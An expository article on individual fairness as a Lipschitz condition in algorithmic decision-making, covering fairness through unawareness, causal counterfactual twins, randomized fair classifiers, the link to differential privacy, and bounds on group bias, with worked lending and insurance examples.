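# Individual fairness as a Lipschitz condition, and causal replacements for its similarity metric

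## Classifiers, protected attributes and causal models

In algorithmic fairness, the field of computer science that studies discrimination by automated decision rules, individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar for a given task receive similar outcomes. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it its standard form, a Lipschitz condition under which two people's outcomes may differ by no more than the distance between the two people. They did not supply the distance, but expected that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would typically propose one. They admitted that justifying the assumption that one would be available was among the hardest parts of their framework. Later researchers have tried to compute the distance from a causal model, a set of equations for how a characteristic such as sex or race affects the rest of a person's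 record.

The decision rules here are classifiers, which take recorded facts about a person, known as features, and return an outcome from a fixed list, such as lend or decline. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A lender might estimate each applicant's probability of repaying and approve everyone above 0.5. Engineers usually fit the scoring rule to past cases, so patterns in those cases, including prejudice, can reappear in the scores. Dwork and colleagues also allow randomized decisions, in which the classifier gives each person a probability of each outcome, such as a 70 per cent chance of approval.

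A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions must not unfairly depend. American law also protects religion and disability, among others. A decision can fairly depend on a protected attribute in some cases, since a doctor may have good reason to consider a patient's sex. Which characteristics to protect is a legal and moral question that comes before the mathematics. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) take the protected attributes as given in each problem, whichever definition of fairness is used.

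### Ignoring the protected attribute

The obvious policy is to delete the protected attribute from the data, which computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness" or "fairness through blindness". This is easy to apply, and anyone can check it by looking at the list of inputs, but it does not guarantee fairness, for two separate reasons.

One problem with deleting a protected attribute is redundant encoding, which means that other features carry the same information. In redlining, the classic case, a bank that refuses to lend in certain neighbourhoods can turn away mostly Black applicants without recording anyone's race. Online records make the problem worse. Dwork and colleagues point out that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost certainly does not hide that a man is gay, and they cite an informal study that predicted men's sexual orientation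 from that of their male friends.

Features can together predict a protected attribute accurately even when each one predicts it only weakly. Suppose a browsing history yields many independent measurements, each normally distributed, and that on each one the average man differs from the average woman by a fifth of a standard deviation. With equal numbers of men and women, the best guess of a person's sex from one measurement is right 54 per cent of the time. With 100 measurements it is right 84 per cent of the time, and with 400 almost 98 per cent. If sex helps to predict the outcome, a learning algorithm with access to those 400 columns can recover most of what a deleted sex column would have contributed, even if nobody intends it to.

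A lending case in Massachusetts shows how innocuous such a feature can look. Until September 2017, the student lender Earnest scored applicants for refinancing partly on the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for the average rate of loan defaults at a given college or university. The figure doesn't refer to anyone's race. But in the *Assurance of Discontinuance* that settled the state's investigation, the Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest's use of it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million to resolve these and several other complaints. *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) dates the settlement to July 2025.

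The other reason is that deleting the attribute can create unfairness that was not there before. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they also tend to buy red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a minimal linear version of this example, let A be 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, let U be aggressiveness, which the insurer cannot observe, and let the preference for red cars be X = A + U. The accident rate is U.

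An insurer that knows both X and A can calculate aggressiveness exactly, as X − A, and charge accordingly. An insurer that discards A must predict from X alone, and its best linear prediction is a fixed fraction of X plus a constant. If half the population belongs to the group and U has variance 1, that fraction is 0.8. Every member of the group then gets a predicted accident rate 0.8 units higher than an equally aggressive driver outside it, solely because of a preference in car colour.

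Dwork and colleagues describe a similar mistake in recruitment. Suppose the most talented students in a minority go into engineering, while those in the majority go into finance. A recruiter who ignores group membership and looks for a finance background will pick the weaker candidates from the minority. In both examples the same feature carries different information in different groups, so the recruiter or insurer needs the protected attribute to interpret it.

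Ignoring the attribute can still narrow the gap between groups with little or no loss of accuracy, as Höltgen and Oliver (2025) show in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, though they accept that the policy guarantees nothing. Much of their argument concerns logistic regression, a common method that adds up weighted features and passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. If gender is one of the features, its single weight lowers every woman's total by the same amount, regardless of her other features. The curve is steepest at a probability of 0.5, where a typical classifier also draws the line between yes and no, so a modest penalty can move many women from yes to no.

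A decision threshold can make the gap in decisions much larger than the gap in the outcomes being predicted. Suppose every man has a predicted chance of 0.55 and every woman a predicted chance of 0.45. Even if both predictions are accurate as averages, so that the underlying gap is ten percentage points, a threshold of 0.5 accepts all the men and none of the women. Höltgen and Oliver apply their analysis to an Austrian algorithm for allocating job training to unemployed people, which used gender as an input. Officials had defended the algorithm by saying that its predictions reflected people's real chances in the labour market, but Höltgen and Oliver found that a model without gender would have performed equally well and treated the groups more equally. Leaving out a protected attribute is therefore sometimes a good modelling choice, but this depends on how the remaining features relate to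 the attribute, which cannot be learned just by deleting it.

### Comparing groups and comparing people

The gap that Höltgen and Oliver measured is a departure from statistical parity, the condition that each outcome occurs at the same rate in every group. For a yes-or-no decision Ŷ and a protected attribute A, it requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

for every pair of groups a and b. If a bank approves 60 per cent of men, it must approve 60 per cent of women. The test looks at results, so a bank cannot pass it merely by leaving gender off the form.

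Demographic parity also constrains only group averages. A university could satisfy it by admitting the best-prepared men and an equal proportion of women chosen at random. A well-prepared woman who was not chosen could fairly complain that she was as well prepared as a man who was admitted, but demographic parity does not compare individuals. Assessing her complaint requires a measure of how similar two applicants are.

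Mathematicians call such a measure a metric. A metric d assigns a number to every pair of people and obeys these rules for all x, y and z:

- d(x, y) ≥ 0, and d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are the same;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x);
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality.

A pseudometric relaxes the first rule by allowing two different people to be at distance zero from each other, though everyone is still at distance zero from themselves. For example, the absolute difference between credit scores is a pseudometric on borrowers, and a nurse and a carpenter who both score 700 are at distance zero. By the triangle inequality, anyone at distance zero from the nurse is also at distance zero from the carpenter, so the population divides into classes whose members are all at distance zero from each other.

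The relaxation matters for fairness because people at distance zero must receive identical treatment if outcomes may differ by no more than the distance between them. A designer who wants a man and a particular woman to receive the same decision can therefore put them at distance zero, which a true metric forbids for two different people. Dwork and colleagues note that their definition needs only a function that is non-negative, symmetric and zero from each person to themselves. The function need not satisfy the triangle inequality, although some of their later theorems assume a true metric. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2023), in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*, likewise acknowledge in a footnote that their "metric" is not one in the rigorous sense. Writers on fairness generally say "similarity metric" whether or not the function is a true metric.

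### Structural causal models and counterfactual twins

Deciding which man and which woman belong at distance zero requires knowing how the protected attribute affects the other features. The red-car example relied on such knowledge when it specified that group membership affected the choice of car but not driving. A structural causal model is a full description of these effects. It has one equation for each observed variable, giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a background variable. The background variable is an unobserved input that stands for everything else that affects the result. The equations cannot be circular, so if education affects income, income cannot also affect education within the same model.

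Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, use a model with three variables, gender G, education E and income I:

G = U_G

E = G + U_E

I = G + 2E + U_I

G is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, each with probability one half. U_E and U_I are independent of each other and of gender, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Ehyaei and colleagues invented the model for illustration and did not estimate its coefficients from any population. They interpret U_E and U_I as intrinsic talents for education and for earning, but the equations require only that these quantities make up whatever gender and education leave unexplained. The scales are arbitrary, so an income of −2 is a low income and not a debt.

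In each equation, the variables on the right determine the one on the left, not the reverse. The second equation means that gender and the background variable together determine education. Rearranging it as G = E − U_E is valid arithmetic, but it does not mean that a degree could change someone's gender. In this model, gender affects income directly, through the G in the third equation, and indirectly, because being male raises education and education raises income.

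An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations alone. This differs from observing that the variable has that value. Among people observed to have an education of 1, about 62 per cent are men, because education runs higher among men in this model, and average income is about 2.62. If a programme instead gave everyone an education of 1, the equation for E would become E = 1, half the population would still be female, and average income would be 2.5. The averages differ by 0.12 because observed education gives some information about gender, while assigned education gives none.

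A counterfactual applies an intervention to one particular person. For example, what would the record of a man with E = 1 and I = 1 have been if he had been a woman? To answer this, Kusner and colleagues use a standard three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

1. Abduction: work out the background values from the person's actual record. From E = G + U_E, his U_E is 1 − 1 = 0. From I = G + 2E + U_I, his U_I is 1 − 1 − 2 = −2.
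2. Action: intervene on the protected attribute. Replace the equation for gender with G = 0.
3. Prediction: run the remaining equations with the background values from the first step. Education is 0 + 0 = 0, and income is 0 + 2 × 0 − 2 = −2.

The resulting record, a woman with E = 0 and I = −2, is his counterfactual twin. It has the features that, according to the model, he would have had if his gender had been different. Her income is 3 lower than his, 1 from the direct effect of gender and 2 from having one less unit of education. If an attribute has more than two values, a person has one twin for each alternative value.

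Abduction was easy here because each background variable is added on, so subtraction recovers it. Models of this form are called additive noise models. In other cases the record leaves the background values uncertain, and the first step produces a probability distribution over them. For example, if the bank records only whether income is above or below zero, then for a man with E = 1 and an income above zero, it can infer only that U_I exceeds −3. His twin's income equals U_I, so it might fall on either side of zero, with almost exactly even odds. His counterfactual under the model is therefore a distribution over possible records for a woman, rather than a single record.

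Kusner and colleagues used this procedure to define counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person and their counterfactual twins receive the same prediction. A bank that wants to treat the man in the example as it would treat a similar woman could compare him with either of two women. One has the same record as he does, with E = 1 and I = 1. Working backwards from that record gives her background values of U_E = 1 and U_I = −1, both higher than his 0 and −2. The other is his counterfactual twin, who has the same background values as he does but a much worse record. The two women may well deserve different decisions, and the rule that similar people should receive similar outcomes does not specify which of them counts as similar to him.

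## The Lipschitz condition as a definition of fairness

Dwork and colleagues leave the question of who is similar to whom to the metric, and make everything else exact. Their definition has five parts:

- V, the set of individuals to classify;
- A, the set of outcomes, such as approve and decline;
- M, a randomized classifier, which gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the outcomes;
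- d, the similarity metric;
- D, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions.

The classifier is fair if, for every x and y in V,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Mathematicians call a function Lipschitz if it never stretches distances by more than a fixed factor, which here is 1. The inequality only limits how differently a classifier may treat two people, so the classifier may treat very different people alike. The inequality also has no term for protected attributes such as race or sex, so it constrains the treatment of two white men in the same way as the treatment of a white man and a Black woman. Any special protection for those attributes has to come through the similarity metric d.

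### Two ways to compare outcomes

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. The total variation distance, also known as statistical distance, is half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

With only two outcomes, total variation is the difference in approval probability. If one applicant has a 70 per cent chance of a loan and another has 60 per cent, their outcomes are 0.1 apart. Total variation never exceeds 1, so d must use the same scale, close to 0 for similar people and close to 1 for very dissimilar people. Dwork and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because whoever writes the metric must fit every degree of difference between people into that range.

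The alternative is the relative ℓ∞ distance, which compares ratios:

D_∞(P, Q) = the largest value, over all outcomes a, of log max{P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a)}.

Under this distance, the fairness condition requires that no outcome be more than e^d(x, y) times as likely for one person as for the other. Ratios have no upper limit, so the designer can make distances as large as they like. Two people are similar if d is much less than 1. If d is much greater than 1, the condition barely constrains how differently they can be treated.

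The two measures differ most for rare outcomes. Suppose a tax office investigates one person with probability 1 in 1,000 and another with probability 1 in 100. The total variation distance is only 0.009, but the relative distance is log 10, or about 2.3. If one person has no chance of an outcome and another has some, the relative distance is infinite. A classifier that satisfies the relative version with finite distances therefore gives everyone some chance of any outcome that is open to somebody else. The relative version is also stricter for any given d, since D_tv is never larger than D_∞.

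### Why fair classifiers randomize

A deterministic classifier gives each person one outcome with certainty. If two people get different outcomes, the total variation distance between their outcome distributions is 1, so the Lipschitz condition allows this only if d(x, y) is at least 1. Under the relative distance, the condition never allows different outcomes for two people when d(x, y) is finite.

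The Lipschitz condition is very restrictive for deterministic decisions, because any two people less than distance 1 apart must get the same decision. Suppose that credit scores run from 300 to 850, and that the distance between two borrowers is the difference in their scores divided by 550. A borrower with a score of 600 is less than distance 1 from every other borrower, so a deterministic lender would have to approve everyone or no one. A randomized lender could instead approve each borrower with probability (score − 300)/550, so that each extra point raised the chance of approval by about 0.18 percentage points.

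Randomizing lowers the decision-maker's expected reward. In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated this loss for a decision-maker who chooses between two actions and learns from the results. They let the probabilities for two people differ by at most K times the distance between them, where K is a constant. (Dwork and colleagues fix K at 1, but multiplying every distance by K has the same effect.) The best unconstrained policy switches abruptly at the boundary where the two actions are equally good, so it can approve one loan applicant and reject another with an almost identical financial profile. Xue and colleagues proved that the best fair policy randomizes only within a distance of 1/K from that boundary and agrees with the unconstrained policy everywhere else. When K is large, the loss is proportional to 1/K².

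A simple case shows where the square comes from. Let applicants' scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let a lender gain s − 0.5 from approving an applicant with score s. Without a fairness constraint, the lender approves everyone above 0.5 and gains 1/8 per applicant on average. With K = 1, the best fair policy is to approve each applicant with probability s, which gains 1/12, a third less. With K = 10, the approval probability rises from 0 at a score of 0.45 to 1 at a score of 0.55, and the lender loses a third of one per cent of the unconstrained gain. Compared with K = 1, the range of scores where approval is uncertain is a tenth as wide, and each mistake within it loses a tenth as much on average, so the total loss is 100 times smaller.

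Xue and colleagues point out that the guarantee is *ex ante*. It applies to people's chances before the draw, and their actual outcomes can still differ. If two identical applicants each have a 50 per cent chance of approval and the lender draws separately for each, they get different decisions half the time. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, add that a randomized classifier may treat even the same person differently on different occasions, which conflicts with ordinary ideas of fairness.

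Wu and colleagues studied a simple remedy. The lender draws one random threshold between 0 and 1, then approves everyone whose approval probability is at least that high. Each person keeps the same chance of approval as before, but everyone now faces the same deterministic rule. If one applicant has a 40 per cent chance and another 30 per cent, separate draws give them different decisions 46 per cent of the time. With a shared threshold, this happens only when the threshold falls between 0.3 and 0.4, or 10 per cent of the time. However, results for the whole pool vary more, because a single high draw can reject nearly everyone. The Lipschitz guarantee also holds only on average over the possible thresholds, since any fixed threshold still separates some people who are nearly identical.

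### Minimizing the vendor's loss

Many classifiers satisfy the condition for a given metric. To choose among them, Dwork and colleagues introduce a vendor, the party that wants people classified, and a loss function L(x, a), which states how much the vendor loses if person x receives outcome a. The vendor's problem is to choose M so as to

minimize the average over x in V of Σ M(x)(a) L(x, a), summed over outcomes a,

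subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y.

The probabilities for each person must also be non-negative and add up to 1. For both choices of D, the problem is a linear program: it minimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints, and standard software can solve it efficiently. However, each pair of people has its own constraint, so the number of constraints grows quickly. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs.

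For example, three applicants, a, b and c, might have distances d(a, b) = 0.1, d(b, c) = 0.3 and d(a, c) = 0.4. The vendor loses 1 for rejecting a, 1 for rejecting b and 3 for accepting c. Without the Lipschitz condition, the vendor would accept a and b, reject c and lose nothing.

Now impose the condition under total variation. If c's chance of acceptance is t, then b's can be at most t + 0.3 and a's at most t + 0.4. The vendor wants both as high as possible, so the expected total loss is

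(1 − (t + 0.4)) + (1 − (t + 0.3)) + 3t = 1.3 + t.

The loss is smallest at t = 0, where the acceptance probabilities are 0.4 for a, 0.3 for b and 0 for c. (The formula holds until a's probability reaches 1, after which the loss rises faster.) A vendor restricted to deterministic rules would have to treat all three applicants alike, and would do best to reject them all, for a loss of 2.

Two applicants whom the vendor wanted to accept now have less than a 50% chance of acceptance, only because the metric puts them close to c. If d(b, c) is 0.8 and d(a, c) is 0.9, with everything else unchanged, b's chance rises to 0.8 and a's to 0.9. The table shows two more variations on the original example.

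| Case | a | b | c | Vendor's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| c farther away: d(b, c) = 0.8, d(a, c) = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Accepting c costs 1.5 instead of 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Relative ℓ∞ distance instead of total variation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

A person's chance of acceptance depends on the vendor's losses as well as the metric. Halving the vendor's loss from accepting c raises c's chance from 0 to 0.6, even though the metric is unchanged.

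The last row shows why a metric has to match the choice of D. Under the relative distance, a's chance of acceptance can be at most e^0.4, or about 1.49, times c's, and b's at most e^0.3, or about 1.35, times c's, so each percentage point of acceptance given to c allows at most 2.84 more points for a and b combined. Since a point for c raises the vendor's loss three times as much as a point for a or b lowers it, the vendor does best to reject everyone. A regulator who supplied these distances with total variation in mind would get a far stricter rule than intended.

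The program covers only the people in V, whom Dwork and colleagues take to be the actual individuals concerned. If V is only a sample, someone has to extend the classifier to everyone else. With two outcomes and total variation, a fair extension always exists if d satisfies the triangle inequality. Suppose a fourth applicant joins the original example, at distance 0.2 from a, 0.2 from b and 0.3 from c. The newcomer's chance must lie between 0.2 and 0.6 to be fair relative to a, between 0.1 and 0.5 relative to b, and at most 0.3 relative to c. Any value from 0.2 to 0.3 satisfies all three. Xue and colleagues use a formula of this kind to turn probabilities for a finite sample into a policy for every possible applicant.

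### Data owners and vendors

Dwork and colleagues do not trust the vendor to apply the condition. Their main example, from online advertising, is a tracking network called x+1, described in a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* article. It collected people's browsing histories, locations and shopping habits, and used them to sort visitors into 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", contained people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income of just over $50,000. The credit card company Capital One used a visitor's group to decide which card to show.

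In this arrangement the network is the data owner, a trusted party that holds the personal records, and Capital One is the vendor. The 66 groups are the outcomes. The network would assign people to groups at random, with probabilities that satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Capital One could still express its commercial preferences through the loss function, but could not override the constraint. Dwork and colleagues argue that this also benefits the vendor, which can invest in market research without worrying that the resulting classifier will break the rules.

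The arrangement works without the network knowing how the vendor uses the outcome, because the condition still holds after post-processing. If M satisfies it and the vendor applies any function f to the outcome, the combined procedure satisfies it too, even if f is random. For example, suppose that two visitors are at distance 0.1 under total variation, and that Capital One assigns one of three cards to each of the 66 groups. The visitors' probabilities of landing in any given set of groups differ by at most 0.1, so their chances of seeing a particular card also differ by at most 0.1.

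This protection holds only if the vendor learns nothing about the visitor except the group. If Capital One also recognised the visitor from its own records, its choice of card would no longer depend on the group alone, and the guarantee would not apply. Repeated draws also weaken the protection. If the network drew a new group for the same visitor every day, Capital One could eventually estimate the visitor's probability of being assigned to each group, and distinguish people whom a single draw would have kept nearly indistinguishable.

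### Differential privacy and the exponential mechanism

The same mathematics appears in differential privacy, a standard that Dwork helped introduce in 2006 for publishing statistics without revealing much about anyone's record. A curator adds random noise to answers about a database, so that any answer would be almost as likely if one person's record were missing. If V is the set of possible databases instead of the set of people, and d(x, y) is ε times the number of records that appear in only one of x and y, then the Lipschitz condition under the relative ℓ∞ distance is exactly ε-differential privacy. With ε = 0.1, adding one record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11.

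Individual fairness therefore generalizes differential privacy. In practice, however, somebody has to judge how similar two loan applicants are, whereas comparing two databases only requires counting the records that differ.

Dwork and colleagues use the connection to borrow the exponential mechanism. It replaces each person x with a random stand-in y from the population, chosen with probability proportional to e^−d(x, y), so that close matches are more likely than distant ones. The vendor can then decide how to treat the stand-in, and the whole procedure remains fair by the post-processing rule. The formula gives the probabilities directly, so there is no linear program to solve.

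Dwork and colleagues state that this mechanism satisfies the condition under the relative distance, but in general the formula needs a small correction. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities, and the totals for x and y can also differ by a factor of up to e^(d(x, y)). The ratio between two people's probabilities can therefore approach e^(2d(x, y)). Using e^(−d(x, y)/2) as the weight restores the condition and changes the results below only by constant factors.

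A vendor wants the stand-in to resemble the real person, so the natural loss is the distance between them. How small this loss can be depends on the population's doubling dimension, which is the smallest k such that 2^k balls of half the radius can always cover any ball. A line has doubling dimension 1, and the dimension increases roughly in proportion to the number of independent directions in which people can differ.

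If the doubling dimension is at most k and no two people are closer than some fixed minimum, the average distance between a person and their stand-in stays below a constant, however large the population. But the constant in the proof grows at least exponentially with k. Dwork and colleagues also proved that for every k of 2 or more, there are populations with doubling dimension proportional to k in which every fair mapping of people to stand-ins has an average loss at least proportional to k.

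The proof of the lower bound uses a population in which a typical person x has about 4^k neighbours within distance k, all well separated from one another. If the average loss were very small, most of these neighbours would usually get stand-ins close to themselves. The Lipschitz condition would then require x's stand-in to fall near each of those neighbours with probability at least about e^−k. Up to a constant factor, these probabilities add up to roughly (4/e)^k, which is impossible for large k because the total would exceed 1. Some loss is therefore unavoidable, and it can increase with the number of ways in which people differ. Dwork and colleagues left open whether the exponential upper bound could be lowered towards the linear lower bound.

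### The objection from identical treatment

A classifier that gives everyone the same outcome satisfies the condition under any metric. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, uses this as a counterexample to the idea that individual fairness defines fairness. He imagines a college admissions system that recommends denying every application. The system treats similar applicants similarly, but those who could have succeeded at the college can rightly complain that the result is unfair.

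Dwork and colleagues mention such classifiers to show that a fair classifier always exists. They choose among the fair classifiers by minimizing a loss function. A college that wants capable students would incur a high loss by rejecting them all, so it would choose a different fair classifier. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, also observe that fairness alone is trivial to achieve and that the challenge is to combine it with accuracy.

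This reply explains why universal rejection should be uncommon, but the loss function represents the vendor's interests, not the applicants'. In the last row of the table, a vendor with ordinary commercial aims rejects all three applicants because that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with the lowest loss. The two applicants it would have liked to accept have the same complaint as Fleisher's students.

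The condition also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. In the original example, acceptance probabilities of 0.6 for a, 0.7 for b and 1 for c satisfy it as well as 0.4, 0.3 and 0 do, since the differences are the same size. Dwork and colleagues consider this neutrality useful. One advertiser may want to reach people with good credit and another may want to reach people with poor credit, and the same metric of creditworthiness can constrain both.

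One could defend the definition by limiting it to discrimination, which concerns how people fare relative to one another. A college that rejects every applicant is not discriminating, even if it wrongs those who deserved a place. This defense is reasonable, but it concedes most of Fleisher's point. A rule that covers only relative treatment needs other rules alongside it, and Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one of several tools for reducing algorithmic bias.

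### Approximate versions

Checking the condition for every pair of people is often impractical, so later researchers relaxed it. The simplest change is to add a small constant, τ. In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) write the condition as |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) + τ, where f is the classifier's prediction. For cases where the metric is known only for a sample of pairs, they weaken it further and require the inequality to hold only on average within each set in a large collection of sets of pairs.

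Rothblum and Yona were concerned with learning from a sample of people. A classifier can be perfectly fair to everyone in its training data and still discriminate against a small group that happens not to appear there. They therefore allow a small fraction of violations. For two people x and x′ drawn at random from the population, a classifier h is approximately fair if

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α.

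Here γ is an additive allowance, as before, and α is the proportion of pairs for which the classifier may break the rule. Under this definition, given enough training data, a classifier that is approximately fair on the sample is very likely to be almost as fair on the population. Rothblum and Yona gave efficient algorithms for learning approximately fair linear and logistic predictors.

Rothblum and Yona also showed that requiring perfect fairness can make an easy problem infeasible. In their construction, a single yes-or-no feature determines the correct answer for everyone. Under one metric, all pairs of people are at distance 1, so fairness imposes no restriction. Under another, each person whose correct answer is yes has a hidden counterpart at distance zero whose correct answer is no, so any perfectly fair classifier must be wrong half the time. They used cryptography to disguise the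 metrics so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish them. An efficient learner that must be perfectly fair therefore has to treat either metric as if it were the second, even when the first would have allowed a perfectly accurate classifier. They acknowledge that these metrics are arguably contrived. The result rules out an efficient method that works for every metric, but one may still exist for the metrics people would actually use.

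The relaxation can leave small groups unprotected. Suppose α is 0.01 and a minority makes up 1 in 200 of the population. Just under 1 per cent of random pairs include a member of that minority, so a classifier could violate the condition in every one of those pairs and still pass. Rothblum and Yona say that their guarantee protects groups much larger than α, but not individuals or small groups. The relaxation therefore loses part of the original condition's appeal, which was that it guaranteed every person fair treatment relative to every other.

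Another variant replaces the Lipschitz condition's proportional limit with two thresholds. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) calls a model fair if any two people within distance ε of each other receive outputs that differ by at most δ. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a slight variation on the Lipschitz property and uses it to compute guarantees that cover all possible pairs of inputs to a neural network. If ε and δ are both 0.1, two applicants at distance 0.001 may have approval probabilities that differ by 0.1, which the Lipschitz condition would forbid. The definition sets no direct limit for two applicants at distance 0.11, although a chain of possible applicants between them may impose one.

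For a classifier that outputs only a label, John and colleagues set δ to zero, so that people within ε must get the same label. If every feature varies continuously and people can differ slightly in all of them while still counting as similar, a chain of steps smaller than ε connects any applicant to any other, so everyone must get the same label. John and colleagues allow a separate threshold for each feature, which can avoid this problem. For example, with a threshold of zero for income and no limit for sex, the test only compares people who have the same income.

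The choice of the radius ε can therefore determine whether a model passes. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) finds that most work focuses on improving the distance function and leaves ε under-specified or dependent on the method, which makes evaluations inconsistent.

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, argue that even a local version of the pairwise condition can be too restrictive, because a few difficult pairs may force large changes to the whole model. They compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people, and use the difference as that person's score. The score identifies individuals the model treats unusually, whereas a pairwise test identifies only pairs. But an average can conceal large differences. Someone with a predicted 50 per cent chance of a loan gets a perfect score if half of their equally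 similar neighbours are predicted certain approval and the other half certain rejection. A person with no similar neighbours also gets a perfect score, so Zhao and Ng report separately how many people the comparison covers.

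## What the condition guarantees for groups

The Lipschitz condition compares people two at a time, so a lender can satisfy it and still approve men far more often than women. Dwork and colleagues showed that the similarity metric limits how large this gap can be. They did not want to replace their condition with statistical parity, which requires equal outcome rates across groups, because a decision-maker can satisfy parity and still treat individuals badly.

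### Why equal rates are not enough

Statistical parity has advantages. If a bank shows its best offer to 30 per cent of a protected group S and 30 per cent of everyone else, then knowing that a person saw the offer doesn't help predict whether they belong to S. Even if other features reveal who belongs to S, a problem called redundant encoding, the bank must still show the offer to both groups at the same rate. But Dwork and colleagues give three examples in which parity holds and the result is plainly unfair.

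"Fairness Through Awareness" calls one failure of statistical parity reduced utility. The recruiter described earlier, who looks for a finance background in every group, can hire the same proportion of each and still pick the weaker minority candidates.

In a self-fulfilling prophecy, the decision-maker deliberately picks unqualified members of S, so that their failures seem to justify rejecting S in future. Picking members of S at random builds the same bad record without malice. A variant apparently occurs in hiring, when a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors but takes less care to invite the strongest ones.

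Subset targeting is possible because parity for S does not imply parity for smaller groups within S. An advertiser could advertise a product to the members of S who are likely to want it, and to an equal proportion of people outside S who almost certainly don't. This satisfies parity, but most of the people who click on the advertisement belong to S. Similarly, an advertiser could satisfy parity for HIV-positive people as a whole while showing an advertisement mainly to those who have AIDS.

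Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, reply that the first two problems shrink if the decision-maker chooses the most accurate rule that satisfies parity, since such a rule selects carefully within every group. This works for an employer who wants good staff, but it does not protect members of S from a vendor who wants them to fail.

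### The largest possible gap

Take two groups, S and T, and a yes-or-no decision. The bias between them is the largest difference in approval rates that any classifier can produce while satisfying the Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues proved that if outcomes are compared by total variation, and d is a metric that never exceeds 1, then

bias(S, T) = d_EM(S, T).

The right-hand side is the earthmover distance, the least total cost of moving one group's distribution onto the other's:

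d_EM(S, T) = min Σ h(x, y) d(x, y).

Here h(x, y) is the share of the population moved from x to y. The minimum is over all plans h that remove exactly S's share from each x and deliver exactly T's share to each y.

The bias cannot exceed this distance. To prove this, suppose the groups are the same size, and pair each member of S with a member of T. The approval probabilities within a pair differ by at most the distance between the two people, so the groups' approval rates differ by at most the average distance across pairs. This is true of every pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance, and that smallest average is the earthmover distance. If the groups differ in size, the same argument works by splitting people into fractions and pairing the fractions.

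Dwork and colleagues use linear programming duality to show that some classifier reaches the limit. Finding the most biased fair classifier is a linear program, which maximizes the gap in approval rates subject to the Lipschitz constraints. Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to move S onto T with the smallest average distance under d. The assumption that d never exceeds 1 ensures that the solution can consist of probabilities, because if the lowest value is 0, no other value can be above 1. The proof also needs the triangle inequality, but it works for a pseudometric.

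For example, let the distance between two borrowers again be the difference in their credit scores divided by 550. S contains borrowers with scores of 500 and 610, and T contains borrowers with scores of 610 and 720. Pairing 500 with 610 and 610 with 720 gives two distances of 0.2, so no fair classifier can produce a gap above 20 percentage points between the groups' average approval rates. Approving each borrower with probability (score − 300)/550 reaches this limit, with average approval rates of 46 per cent in S and 66 per cent in T.

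The theorem describes the worst case, and a particular classifier may come closer to parity. The same approval formula gives equal rates to any two groups with the same average score, even if one group's scores are much more spread out and the earthmover distance is well above zero. The condition guarantees parity for every fair classifier only if the earthmover distance is zero.

With more than two outcomes, the earthmover distance still bounds the total variation distance between the groups' overall outcomes. It is also an upper bound under the stricter relative ℓ∞ distance, but the largest possible gap may then be smaller. Dwork and colleagues left the exact size of that gap open.

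### Two clusters of borrowers

The limit can be very loose. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which S is a tenth of the total and the metric, based on something like credit scores, divides everyone into two clusters. With 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| Group | Low credit | High credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| T | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Suppose the distance is 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters. S is 90 per cent low-credit and T is 10 per cent low-credit, so moving S onto T means carrying 80 per cent of S across a distance of 1, which makes the earthmover distance 0.8. A lender can therefore show a better loan to everyone with high credit and a worse one to everyone else, so that 10 per cent of S and 90 per cent of T get the better offer.

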